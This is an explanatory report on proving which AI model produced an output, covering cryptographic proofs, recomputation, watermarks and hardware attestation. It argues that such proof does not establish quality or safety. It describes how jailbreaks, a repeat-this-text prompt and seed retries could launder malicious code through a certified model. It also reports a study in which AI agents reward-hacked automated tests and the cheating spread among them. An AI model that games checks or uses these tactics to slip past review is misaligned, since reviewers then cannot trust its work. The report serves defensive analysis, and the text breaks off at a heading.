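# Why proof that an AI model produced an output does not show the output is good or safe, and why one jailbreak prompt can be enough

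## What do origin, quality and safety mean for an AI's output?

Proof of origin is evidence that a specified model produced a specified output. The evidence may be cryptographic, so that anyone can check it by calculation without trusting the sender, or it may rest on something weaker, such as a company's signature. Such proofs are useful because text and code from different models look much alike, and a customer who pays for one model cannot easily tell whether another one answered. A valid proof shows which model produced the output, but not whether the output is good or safe. People easily confuse these questions because a proof that names a well-tested model sounds like a recommendation of whatever the model wrote.

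### Models, prompts and outputs

A language model is a program that continues text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers that the developer adjusts during training and then usually leaves fixed. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a system for proving what a model computed, uses the open model Qwen2.5-32B as its running example. That model has roughly 32 billion weights and a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens.

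The prompt is all the input that the model receives before it answers, which is more than what the user types. A company that sells access to a model often puts its own instructions ahead of the user's question, and the model may also receive uploaded files, earlier parts of the conversation or search results. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), which describes a proof system for commercial services, therefore counts hidden prompts and injected content as part of the computation that a proof has to cover, although the user never sees them. The output is whatever the model returns, such as an answer, a contract or a file of code.

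The model produces its output one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a sampling rule turns the scores into a choice. The usual rule gives token *i* the probability

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the token's score and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the top token if the number falls below 0.67, the middle one if it falls between 0.67 and 0.91, and the last one otherwise. At T = 0.5 the top token's share rises to 87%. At temperature zero the program takes the highest-scoring token every time.

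This is why one prompt can give different outputs. The model computes the scores for each new token from all the text so far, so a different draw near the start can lead to a different program at the end. The draws come from a random-number generator that starts from a number called the seed, and anyone who fixes the seed and everything else can in principle repeat the whole run. Solberg writes the output as F(W, x, r), where W is the weights, x the prompt and r the seed. The formula leaves out small rounding differences on ordinary servers, which depend on the hardware routines and on how the server groups requests. These differences can change one token and therefore the tokens after it, so even temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer twice.

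A prompt sets the probability of each possible answer, and the model's answer is drawn at random according to those probabilities. Beaver, a framework for bounding how often a model obeys a stated rule, starts from this view. It computes bounds because an exact figure would require adding up the probabilities of too many texts. With Qwen's vocabulary, there are about 10^518 different sequences of 100 tokens.

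### Three claims about one file

Suppose a stranger hands over a file of code and says that a particular model wrote it, that it works, and that it will do no harm. The first claim is about origin, the second about quality and the third about safety. An output is of good quality if it is correct, works and meets its specification. It is safe if using or releasing it causes no serious harm, including harm that someone intended. Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false.

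| The file | Did the named model write it? | Does it do its job? | Is it safe to use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A routine that sorts customer names correctly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A calendar for a game that wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year | Yes | No | Yes |
| A program that quietly copies saved passwords to a stranger's server | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same sorting routine, typed by a human programmer | No | Yes | Yes |
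| A drug-dose calculator from some other model, with a decimal point in the wrong place | No | No | No |

The password thief gets a "yes" for quality because it does exactly what its author wanted. Quality is always relative to a specification, so anyone judging quality has to state whose specification they are using. The dose calculator shows that poor quality can cause harm, but poor quality can also prevent it, as when a bug crashes the password thief on start-up. Safety also depends on use. A program that searches a network for unlocked machines is a routine tool for the network's owner, but an intruder can use it to find machines to break into. For this reason, *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* treats a safety claim as meaningful only if it specifies the system, the intended use, the assumptions and the threat model (who might attack and how).

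An output's high quality is not evidence of its origin either. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), a post from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warns that judging a model's identity from its output is unreliable even when the output is of high quality. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, explains that a reply would still seem competent if a provider had sent the request to a cheaper model or an intruder had altered the text on its way out.

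Others distinguish origin from quality using different terms. Project VAIL's *Building a Vocabulary for AI Assurance* uses "verifiability" for the ability to prove that an output came from the model it supposedly came from, and "accuracy" for giving correct answers to objective questions. In an example from *verifiable ai inference* (2026), Alice sends Bob a security review of some code, written by an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks), and Bob wants to know that this agent really produced this review from this input. With a proof, he can use the review without paying to run the agent again. As the post stresses, this is useful only if Bob already trusts the agent to review code well. The proof lets him extend that trust to the review, but it doesn't correct the trust if it was misplaced.

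A claim of origin also needs exact wording. The blog post *proof validity is not statement validity* imagines a supplier that uses a neural network, the kind of program that underlies language models, to inspect turbine blades. A proof that a neural network ran and returned the status "worn" could be valid even if the image came from a different aircraft. The maintenance department needs to know that the approved version ran with the right settings on an image of this aircraft, taken at this inspection.

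Origin in this sense identifies a model, not a person. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) distinguishes three parties a text might be traced to: the model, the model's owner and the prompter. Somebody investigating a harmful file usually cares most about the prompter, who stays anonymous if the proof names only the model. Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *provenance in the age of generative ai* (2023) proposed attaching a fuller, signed record to a chatbot's output. The record could state which model wrote the output and when, what the prompt was, and whether the model's first response had set off a safeguard.

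### A company that accepts certified code

The rest of this report uses the example of a company that maintains a piece of software and takes contributions from outsiders. The company has tested a model, found that it writes decent code and refuses requests for malicious code, and put it on an approved list. It now accepts a file only with proof that the approved model wrote it. The contributor chooses the prompt, runs the model, and submits the file with the proof. The company hopes this will let it do without a reviewer, meaning a person or a model that reads an output and decides whether to accept it.

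The company is invented, but people have proposed rules much like this one. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) lists four uses that Anthropic sees for its prototype proof system, including letting users verify where a text came from and letting regulators ensure that only approved models are served. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) quotes an even closer case from Anthropic's researchers, in which a developer says that an advanced cybersecurity model has checked a software library for vulnerabilities, but the library's users cannot verify this. A proof could confirm that the model ran, but the developer would still have decided what to ask it.

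In the company's case, the contributor writes the prompt, can run it as many times as they have the patience and money for, and can discard every output except the one they want to submit. Whether the company sees the prompt depends on the method of proof. Solberg's verifier needs the whole prompt to check anything, while Song's system can keep the provider's part of the prompt secret. An honest contributor might ask for a function that reads dates and submit the tidiest of three attempts, but the rule also has to work when contributors are dishonest.

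### "There is" and "for every"

One working key is enough to prove that some key opens a lock, and anyone who has that key can check in a second. The claim that no key except the owner's opens the lock covers every possible key, including those nobody has cut yet. Trying a thousand other keys without success makes that claim more believable but doesn't prove it, and a single other key that opens the lock disproves it.

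Proof of origin is a "there is" claim. In Solberg's notation, for a file y and a model with weights W:

there is a prompt x and a seed r such that F(W, x, r) = y

Some methods also reveal x and r, which gives the company more to examine. The claim is still about a single run of the model.

The company wants to conclude something else, namely that the file is safe because this model wrote it. It has not read the file, so the conclusion has to rest on the model alone, and it follows only if the model never produces anything harmful for anyone:

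for every prompt x and every seed r, F(W, x, r) is safe

The safety claim has to hold "for every" prompt because the contributor picks the prompt and could type anything. If the company wrote all the prompts itself, it would need assurance only about its own few hundred requests for date functions and sorting routines, and ordinary testing might provide much of that assurance. The claim is false if there is even one prompt that, with some seed, yields a harmful file. A contributor who finds such a prompt can submit the file with a genuine proof of origin.

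Tests provide very different evidence for the two kinds of claim. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* describes a charity whose AI agent can access confidential donor records and leaks nothing in 10,000 tests. Someone might report that no leak occurred in those tests, that the agent passed the evaluation, that it will not leak in real use, or that it cannot leak. Each statement needs stronger evidence than the one before, and people move from the weakest to the strongest without noticing. Qwen's vocabulary allows more than 10^103 prompts of just 20 tokens, so 10,000 tests can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

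A proof can cover every case even when there are too many cases to check. For example, a two-line argument proves that the sum of two even numbers is always even. The argument uses the definition of an even number rather than a collection of examples. A comparable guarantee for a language model would have to come from its structure or from the safeguards around it, since no list of tests could supply it.

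With random sampling, a prompt may lead to a harmful file only once in 5,000 runs. A tester who tries it ten times will most likely see nothing wrong, even though the strict "for every" claim is false. Such a low rate is good enough for some purposes, but it is less reassuring when a contributor can rerun the prompt and keep only the result they want.

The company could ignore the model and examine the file, but it would then have to show that the program behaves properly for every input. For example, a login routine that admits anyone who types one secret phrase will pass every test that leaves out the phrase.

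### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Safeguards are all the measures developers take to stop harmful output. They include filters, monitoring, bans on the accounts of people who misuse the service, and refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests. A filter is a separate program or model that reads prompts or outputs and blocks some of them. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) identify two natural places for a filter, either in front of the model, where it can stop prompts, or behind it, where it can stop answers.

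A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a model to produce output its safeguards should prevent. The company's dishonest contributor needs only a jailbreak that produces the harmful file once. A universal jailbreak is a reusable one that works on most harmful requests in a domain. For example, it might be a fixed passage of text into which an attacker can insert a different request for malicious code each time.

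The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers within a stated number of attempts. If a tester tries each of 100 harmful requests once and the model answers 5, the rate at one attempt is 5%. If the tester tries each request up to ten times and the model answers 30 of them at least once, the rate at ten attempts is 30%, for the same model with the same safeguards. A percentage quoted without the number of attempts is therefore hard to interpret or compare with another.

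## How can anyone prove that a particular model produced an output?

A proof establishes only its exact statement, so two proofs that both seem to show "this model wrote this text" may establish quite different things. Solberg spells out an unusually complete statement for Sable, a system from November 2026. Its five parts are a commitment to the model's weights, a decoding policy, the prompt, the generated tokens, and a nonce (a random number used only once). Leaving out any of them would make forgery possible.

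### What the statement has to fix

The commitment is a short fingerprint of all the weights. A program makes it with a hash function, which turns any data into a short string so that nobody can feasibly find other data with the same string. The program hashes pieces of the weights, then repeatedly hashes the results together until one string remains. Changing a single weight changes that string. Without a commitment, a forger could run any model, including one trained to write malicious code, and truthfully prove that "a model" had produced the file. The verifier also has to get the fingerprint from someone other than the forger. Anyone can recompute an open model's fingerprint from the published weights, but for a closed model the verifier has to trust the developer's claim that the fingerprint belongs to the advertised model.

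The decoding policy records the temperature, the maximum length and the tokens that end a reply. Without this policy, a server could secretly raise the temperature. In the toy vocabulary with scores 2, 1 and 0, going from T = 1 to T = 2 raises the chance of the least likely token from 9% to 19%. The server could also cut the reply short. If the model's full answer were "This library is safe if you turn off remote login," the server could stop after "safe" and still prove that the model generated those words. Sable accepts a reply only if it ends with a stop token or reaches the maximum length. The verifier still has to read the policy, because a maximum of four tokens would permit the same cut.

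The verifier needs the complete prompt. Otherwise, a server could secretly put "recommend our partner's product" in front of a customer's question and still prove that the model gave the answer. Sable's verifier therefore turns the text into tokens itself and rejects a proof that covers a longer, partly hidden sequence. The generated tokens tie the proof to one reply. Without them, the proof would show only that the model had answered the prompt, and a forger could attach it to a different file.

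The nonce stops the server from choosing its luck. The client picks it, and the sampling seed follows from it:

r = hash(nonce, weight commitment, hash of the prompt, policy)

If a server's operator could choose the seed, they could try different seeds until the model produced the reply they wanted. A reply with a 9% chance would take about 11 tries on average. Solberg notes that the operator can still refuse to answer until a nonce arrives that produces the reply they want, so clients should count refusals. The nonce has no effect on the reply at temperature zero.

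Sable's nonce constrains a server that answers someone else's prompt, but not the company's contributor, who can edit the prompt. The seed depends on the prompt, so adding one space gives a new random draw even if the company supplies the nonce.

### Proving every step of the computation

The strongest method proves all the arithmetic between the prompt and the reply. This requires a computation with only one right answer, so Solberg removes the small rounding differences between runs by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and fixes every rounding step. This version behaves slightly differently from the original. On a standard sample of Wikipedia text, the two agree on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the whole-number version scores 81.8% and the original 83.2%. A company that had tested the original Qwen2.5-32B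 would need to test the whole-number version too, because the proof applies to that version.

The prover runs the model, records the intermediate numbers (about 83 billion of them for a text of 4,096 tokens) and commits to them with a hash. The verifier then tests the record at random. A small example shows why random tests work so well. Suppose the prover claims that

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], AB = [19 22; 43 51]

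where semicolons separate the rows. The last entry should be 50. The verifier picks a random vector, say v = (3, 10), and computes A(Bv), which is (277, 629). Multiplying the claimed product by v gives (277, 639), so the claim is false. The error would have escaped only if the second random number had been zero. By the schoolbook method, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps, but this check takes about n².

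Sable uses a related but more elaborate test, the sumcheck protocol, which reduces a claim about a very large sum to a claim about a single random point. For steps that are not simple sums and products, such as exponentials, the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a public table. The prover takes its random challenges from a hash of everything it has committed to so far, so changing the record to suit a challenge would also change the challenge. The proof is a file that anyone can check later without contacting the prover or holding the weights.

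### How a false proof could get through

A proof system is sound if a forger with realistic computing power has only a tiny chance of getting a false statement accepted. Solberg puts that chance at 2^−103, or about one in 10^31, for a single attempt against Sable. A forger can retry by computing more hashes, but the chance of success grows at most in proportion to the number of hashes. After 2^60 hashes, about a billion billion, it would still be at most 2^−43, or about one in nine trillion.

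These figures are based on the assumptions that the hash function behaves as if it were random and that the verifier's rules have no gaps. Gaps are easy to leave. For example, Sable does its arithmetic modulo the prime 2,130,706,433, so numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, and an equation can hold modulo the prime but be false for the actual numbers. One of Solberg's test forgeries exploits this to change every token that a small model generates. Sable rejects the forgery, but would have accepted it if the limit on the size of one number had been slightly looser.

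Researchers at Anthropic tried to rule out such gaps in their prototype, FlashProve, by proving its protocol correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. Pogorelec reports that they do not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. They supply a slow verifier written in Lean as a reference, and it agreed with the fast one on every test proof. The prover has no formal check of this kind. A faulty prover matters less for soundness, because the verifier decides which proofs to accept, but it could still leak secrets.

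A valid proof does not necessarily keep the model secret. A proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing except that the statement it proves is true. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, because each one exposes a few of the encoded weights, and about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct the whole model. Solberg therefore intends Sable for open models. FlashProve's proofs hide the weights. Song's system, FlashProve-Next, is meant to hide the model's private reasoning too and to leave the provider's normal serving software unchanged. So far it takes about 450 seconds of GPU time to prove a run of a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

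### What the proofs cost

Proof generation has sped up so much that figures from two years ago are out of date. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) collected several of the older figures, and *Maverick* (2026) gives the time for a single FlashProve proof. The hardware differs from row to row.

| System | Model | What one proof covers | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama-2-13B | One run of the model | 803 seconds, after 986 to commit to the weights |
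| ZKTorch, 2025 | Llama-2-7B | One token | 2,646 seconds |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B | A prompt and its whole reply, 4,096 tokens together | 92.5 seconds |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | By default, one new token after 1,024 tokens of text | 58.8 seconds alone, about 9 each in batches of 24 |

Karvonen and colleagues repeated an estimate, based on the older figures, that proving a 2,000-token reply would take 18 days. That assumes a separate proof for each token. But the model can process a finished reply in one pass, and Sable proves only that pass. Solberg finds that Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per weight and per token. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token text at public GPU prices. The proof is a 135 MiB file, which one processor core can check in 19 seconds.

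Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof of the same Llama 4 model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve's published speed of about 110 tokens a second counts the text the model reads. Under the default setting, each proof checks only the next token. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but applies a looser standard than requiring that the model would have picked each one. Solberg adds that FlashProve does not check random sampling, and that a reply cut short passes as a shorter reply. FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally.

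*Maverick*, which shares its name with the Llama model, has the client check the matrix products as they arrive, using random tests like the one above, so the server does no work beyond running the model. For Llama 4, whose weights take up about 400 GB, the client stores 3.3 GB. These tests convince only the person who chose the random numbers and kept them secret. They suit a customer connected to a provider, but a contributor could not give the company a record of them as proof.

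### Running the model again

A verifier who has the weights can use the simpler method of repeating the run. *AViD Workshop 2026*, the research organisation FAR.AI's account of a meeting on verifying AI development, lists this method, recomputation, alongside zero-knowledge proofs and confidential computing. But rounding differences can make a repeated run produce a different output. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a Qwen model with 235 billion weights, given the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different outputs.

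The Token-DiFR method measures how far each token is from what the verifier would have generated with the same seed. To sample a token, the program adds random noise g_i, fixed by the seed, to each token's score z_i and picks the token with the largest value of z_i + T·g_i. This gives the same probabilities as before. With the scores 2, 1 and 0 again, T = 1 and noise of 0.1, 1.5 and −0.3, the totals are 2.1, 2.5 and −0.3, so the program picks the middle token. If the provider claims to have drawn the token with score 2, the gap between that token's total and the largest total is 0.4. If it claims the token with score 0, the gap is 2.8. The verifier feeds the whole text through its own copy of the model in one pass, averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with what honest servers produce. Over 98% of an honest server's tokens match the verifier's exactly.

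A provider can save money by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which makes the model smaller and slightly different. Token-DiFR detects this within 300 output tokens, scoring above 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, with false alarms held to 1%. Detecting a subtler change, such as compression of only the model's working memory of the conversation, typically takes 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The standard score could not reliably detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 in one of the larger models tested when the verifier and provider used different hardware.

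This check requires no extra computation from the provider. The verifier runs one pass, which is typically three to five times faster per token than generating the text. Nobody has to trust the provider, but the verifier needs the weights, so outsiders can check only open models. For a closed model, they have to trust the developer or an auditor with access. A verifier who tests only at temperature zero can also miss a provider that runs the claimed model at that setting and a cheaper one at other settings.

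Average scores are better at catching a provider that swaps models than a contributor who edits a model's output. A provider that swaps models leaves traces in everything it serves, and a verifier can sample its traffic. Karvonen and colleagues recommend testing batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, and the verdict applies to the batch as a whole. A contributor who changed one line in a long file might barely move the mean. The company would do better to look at the largest gaps as well. Karvonen and colleagues found that scores that emphasise rare, large deviations were better at catching occasional sampling faults.

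### Why a matching fingerprint may not mean that the model wrote the text

A compressed model often picks the same tokens as the original, so comparing tokens reveals less than comparing activations, the numbers inside the model. *TOPLOC* has the provider send a compact fingerprint of these activations, which the verifier compares with its own after running the same text. In its tests, this method detected changed models, prompts and numerical precision with no errors. Karvonen and colleagues say that its single threshold for all models fails on small changes such as compression. In their experiments, though, *TOPLOC*'s fingerprints also detected 4-bit compression from few tokens when used with a separately trained threshold. Their own version, Activation-DiFR, needs two tokens to detect it and sends 25% to 75% less data.

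These checks have a weakness that more precise measurement cannot fix. To make a fingerprint, the provider runs a text through the model and records the activations, but the model will process any text, whoever wrote it. A dishonest contributor could write the password-stealing program from the earlier table by hand, run it through the approved model once, and submit the real activations. The company would repeat the run and find a perfect match, even if the model would have refused to write the program.

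In the notation used for Sable, the company wants to know that y = F(W, x, r), meaning that the model's own choices led to this file. The fingerprint shows only that running W over x followed by y gives certain activations, and every possible y gives some activations. Karvonen and colleagues describe this as proof that someone can reconstruct the computation, which is weaker than proof that the model generated the text. The check still works well against a provider that wants to save money, because the provider has to run the right model to make the right fingerprint. To prove that the model generated the text, the verifier must also check the sampling, as Sable and Token-DiFR do.

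### Checking a random sample of the steps

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, published in March, also use activations, but they don't require the verifier to run the model. The server commits to every activation. The verifier picks one number at random from the final layer and checks that it follows from the numbers feeding into it:

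a_j = φ(Σ_i w_ij a_i)

Here w_ij are the weights on the incoming connections and φ is a fixed function. The verifier then picks one of the incoming numbers, checks it the same way, and works back to the input. Anchuri and colleagues rejected a simpler test that would check isolated numbers anywhere in the model, because false outputs tended to show up only in the late layers, so most spot checks would pass.

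This cuts the time to make a proof from minutes to milliseconds, and the proofs are only moderately larger, but it gives up some certainty. The formal argument covers a server that runs a substantially different model, and no such server passed in the experiments. The researchers only conjecture that the check would also catch a server that constructs false activations by some cleverer method, though the attacks they tried on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B failed. The proofs also reveal some of the model's internal values.

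Repeating a weak check makes it more likely to catch cheating. If a single check caught a cheating server 20% of the time, the server would escape 20 independent checks with probability 0.8^20, or about 1%. A provider that answers millions of requests can face that many checks every day. But a malicious contributor needs to get only one file accepted, so the company would have to check many paths for each file.

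Anchuri and colleagues also describe a protocol for two competing servers, at least one of which must be honest. If their answers differ, a referee repeatedly halves the disputed part of the computation until one small step remains, then checks that step. Narrowing 32 billion steps to one takes about 35 rounds. The result depends on the two servers not working together.

### Hardware, signatures and watermarks

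Attested hardware relies on trust in a chip instead of a mathematical proof. The manufacturer puts a secret key into the processor. When the machine starts, the processor hashes the program and model it loads, and later signs a message linking that hash to the output. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key. The model can run at close to normal speed because nobody has to prove the individual steps, but the verifier has to trust the manufacturer, the chip's design and the attested program. A fault in any of these, or a stolen key, can produce a valid certificate for a false claim. The risk is greater when the suspected forger owns the machine and can attach equipment to it, as a contributor could.

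A provider's signature takes even less computation. The company that serves the model signs a record of the run, like the one the Harvard Library Innovation Lab proposed, and anyone can check the signature almost instantly. If the contributor alters one character, the signature no longer matches. The verifier has to trust the provider to tell the truth and keep its key safe, since a provider that substitutes a cheaper model can just as easily sign a record with the false name. For code from a closed model that its developer serves directly, a signature may be enough. It doesn't help when the contributor runs an open model at home, because the contributor is then the only available signer.

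Watermarks put the evidence into the text itself. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary at each step into "green" and "red" tokens, and the sampler slightly favours green. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a text has 200 tokens. Without the watermark, about 100 would be green, with a standard deviation of 7, and the probability of 140 or more would be around one in a hundred million. Watermarking adds little computation, and the mark can survive copying and light editing, unlike a signature on the exact file.

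A watermark identifies whoever holds the key, so it identifies a particular model only if the developer gives each model its own key. Anchuri and colleagues classify watermarks as a solution to a different problem, that of showing that some AI produced a text. Rewriting the text can remove the watermark, and code often allows too little choice of tokens to carry a strong one. People who run an open model themselves can turn the watermark off. Someone who steals the key, or learns the pattern from many samples, may be able to put the watermark on text the model never wrote.

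### What proof of origin is good at

Substituted models are the clearest case. Karvonen and colleagues describe tests of companies serving the open model Kimi K2, in which some companies' versions were only 61% to 72% similar to a reference version in how they used tools. Such a difference may be an honest mistake. A fault in Anthropic's service once lasted for weeks and kept the model from choosing the most likely tokens, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions. A shared-seed check is designed to catch faults like this as well as fraud. Anchuri and colleagues also consider a provider that shows auditors an unbiased model but gives users a biased one. If the provider has to prove each answer against the same commitment, auditors and users can confirm that they are dealing with the same model.

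A proof also helps detect tampering before the output reaches the reader. If an intruder inserts a line into a file after the model has finished, the tokens no longer match the statement, and a Sable proof fails. The verifier does not need to know where the change happened or who made it.

False attribution becomes harder in the same way. People can write a damaging answer and say that a competitor's model gave it, or write a security review and credit it to a respected model. If claims must come with a sound proof that covers sampling, both of these fail unless the named model produces those words for the stated prompt. The company's contributor could no longer pass off a file they wrote themselves as the approved model's work, and would have to find a prompt that makes the model write it.

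## Why does proof of origin not show that an output is good or safe?

A contributor who wants to slip malicious code past the company has to find a prompt that makes the approved model write it. The value of a proof of origin depends on how hard that is. The argument has four steps:

1. A valid proof shows that some prompt, with some seed, led the model to this file.
2. A person chose the prompt, and could change it or run it again until the file suited them.
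3. The same person could have obtained an equally valid proof for any other file they could get the model to produce, including the most harmful one.
4. If the company knows nothing else about the file or the person, the proof therefore guarantees no more than the model's behaviour on the worst prompt that this person could find.

Step 4 is about what the company can rely on, so it can hold even if most certified files are fine. It is also a weaker claim than saying every prompt must be safe. People will only ever try a tiny fraction of the 10^103 possible prompts of 20 tokens, and a harmful prompt that nobody can find does no damage. But a criminal group with money and a collection of old jailbreaks will get more out of the model than a student with a free afternoon. The proof looks the same whichever of them sent the file, so the company has to plan for the most capable person who might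 attack it.

The harm comes when the company dismisses its reviewer because it now has proofs. The company's rule alone makes nothing worse, since an attacker could always write malicious code by hand.

A model can execute correctly and still give a wrong answer, and the proof of that wrong answer will be valid. Some vendors encourage readers to overlook this. Chainlink, a company that supplies data to blockchains, defines verifiable inference on its web page *Verifiable Inference in Artificial Intelligence* as a guarantee that a model executed correctly, then adds that this "ensures AI outputs are accurate and trustworthy". *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey by Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), makes the more careful claim that a certificate shows that the output came from running a given program on a given input. It makes the same distinction for data that a program fetches from the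 web, where a proof can show that a weather report came from a particular site but not that it is raining in New York.

### Asking the model to repeat a text

The simplest way to get a chosen file out of a model is to put the file in the prompt. The contributor types "Repeat the following text exactly, with no comment", pastes in a program, and runs the model. The model returns the program. The model did generate every token from that prompt, so a system like Sable, which checks the sampling as well as the arithmetic, accepts the proof.

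A repeat prompt brings back the attack with a hand-written program, which those sampling checks had blocked. The model does generate the program, but the contributor is still its author in every sense that matters to the company.

Current models can copy text easily. If a model copies each token correctly with probability 0.9999, it copies a 2,000-token file without error with probability 0.9999^2000, or about 82%. A contributor who gets an error can run the prompt again. Setting the temperature to zero removes errors caused by random sampling.

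Refusal training is the main obstacle. If the pasted program plainly steals passwords, the model may refuse to repeat it, and the company's rule then works as a rough review. But the prompt asks the model to copy the program, not to look for faults, so it will probably copy the calendar that treats 1900 as a leap year. Often the harm also depends on facts the model doesn't have. A routine that sends error reports to a web address is ordinary if the company owns the address and a leak if the contributor does, and the program's text is the same in both cases.

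Prompts that tell a model to repeat text work for prose too. Someone who wants to embarrass a developer can have its model repeat an offensive paragraph, then publish the paragraph with a genuine proof. Readers who see the prompt will dismiss the paragraph, but if the proof hides the prompt, they will see only that the model produced those words.

The Royal Society's *Generative AI, content provenance and a public service internet*, a note on a workshop held with the BBC in September 2022, discusses signed records that show where a picture came from and how people have edited it. Participants pointed out that someone could cheat such a system by taking a picture of a picture. The camera's record would correctly show that it took the photograph, even if the photograph was of a printed fake. For reasons like this, C2PA, the coalition behind the main standard for such records, claims only to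 give information about an image's origins, not to verify that the image is truthful. Participants also worried that people may take a "verified" label to mean that the content is trustworthy, even though the label refers only to its origin.

### What changes if the company sees or sets the prompt

If the proof reveals the prompt, the company can spot the plain repeat trick at once. More generally, the contributor can no longer submit any file that they could obtain only with a prompt the company would reject on reading it. How much this helps depends on the prompt. A one-sentence request for a function that reads dates leaves little room to dictate a back door, but a long specification could state on its thirtieth page that the login routine should accept an empty password in "test mode", and the model would write the code as specified. Someone at the company would have to read the specification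 as carefully as they would have read the code.

Prompts also contain material that looks like background. Vaid (2026) measured its effect in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents running on six leading models to study reward hacking, or cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among teammates who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

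The effect carried over to new work. When agents were given a new problem and an empty record, 70% cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record. Marking the cheat as rejected did little to prevent cheating, and 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected it. A contributor could paste in a project history containing one accepted cheat, and a reader skimming the prompt would see nothing that looked like an attack.

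The company gains more by writing the prompt itself, because it can then test that exact prompt. If it finds no defects in 3,000 runs, it can be 95% confident that the prompt's defect rate is below about 1 in 1,000. The contributor may still be able to try many seeds and keep the worst result, so the company should also supply the nonce and count the runs that the contributor declines to hand over. The table shows how the meaning of a valid proof changes as the contributor loses control.

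| Who controls what | Which files could come with a valid proof |
|---|---|
| The contributor writes the prompt and hides it | Anything the contributor can get the model to produce |
| The contributor writes the prompt and shows it | Anything the model produces for a prompt that looks acceptable to the company |
| The company writes the prompt, and the contributor chooses among seeds | Anything that turns up for this request within the number of runs the contributor can afford |
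| The company sets the prompt and the nonce, and counts every run | One ordinary answer to this request |

In the arrangement in the bottom row, the contributor only supplies computing time. That can be worth paying for, but it no longer brings in other people's ideas. Letting an agent search the web or open files also weakens the arrangement, because whoever wrote them has written part of the prompt. As the weather example shows, a proof that the agent fetched the right page does not show that the page's content can be trusted.

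### When test results carry over

A good argument for proof of origin is that, without it, a provider could test one model and serve another. If a model did well on a fair test, and a proof shows that the same model wrote the output, we should be able to infer something about the output from the test results.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, built this link for models whose weights are secret. The provider runs the model on a set of test questions and makes a proof for each answer. Every proof contains the same hash of the weights. The provider then publishes the score with these proofs, or with a single proof that they are all valid and that the score follows from them. A user who later receives an answer from the provider can ask for a proof of it. If the hash in that proof matches the one published with the score,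 the answer came from the model that was tested.

Because proofs are slow, South and colleagues suggest a "predict, then prove" approach, in which the user gets the answer immediately and the proof later. Users can also challenge a random sample of answers, which takes less work and still makes it risky to swap models secretly. The demonstrations used small models, including networks that read handwritten digits and a small language model answering a sample of programming problems. The full set of test proofs for the simplest digit reader took up less than 100 MB. The approach has since become a recognised branch of the field. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covers proofs that a claimed computation produced a training, testing or inference result.

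This defence succeeds for ordinary requests. Suppose a hospital chooses which scans to send to an outside provider and receives every result. If the model made 10 errors on 10,000 similar scans, its error rate is about 0.1%, with a 95% range of roughly 0.05% to 0.18%. The hospital can expect about that rate on its own patients because the proof shows that the results came from the tested model. Project VAIL makes the same case for loan approvals and military deployments, where it is critical that decisions come from models tested for that purpose.

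In this example, the hospital can rely on the test score only if its scans resemble the test scans and no one chooses which results it sees. South and colleagues discuss a case where the first condition fails. A facial recognition system can have a good overall score while doing much better on white and male faces, so the score misleads anyone whose users are mostly women. The company's contributor breaks both conditions, because they can write prompts unlike anything in the test and they hand over only the outputs they like.

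South and colleagues used proof software called EZKL, whose developers don't claim that a proof shows an output is good or safe. *Security*, a page in EZKL's documentation, describes such proofs as one component of a larger system and warns users about attacks on the neural network itself.

### How selection changes the odds

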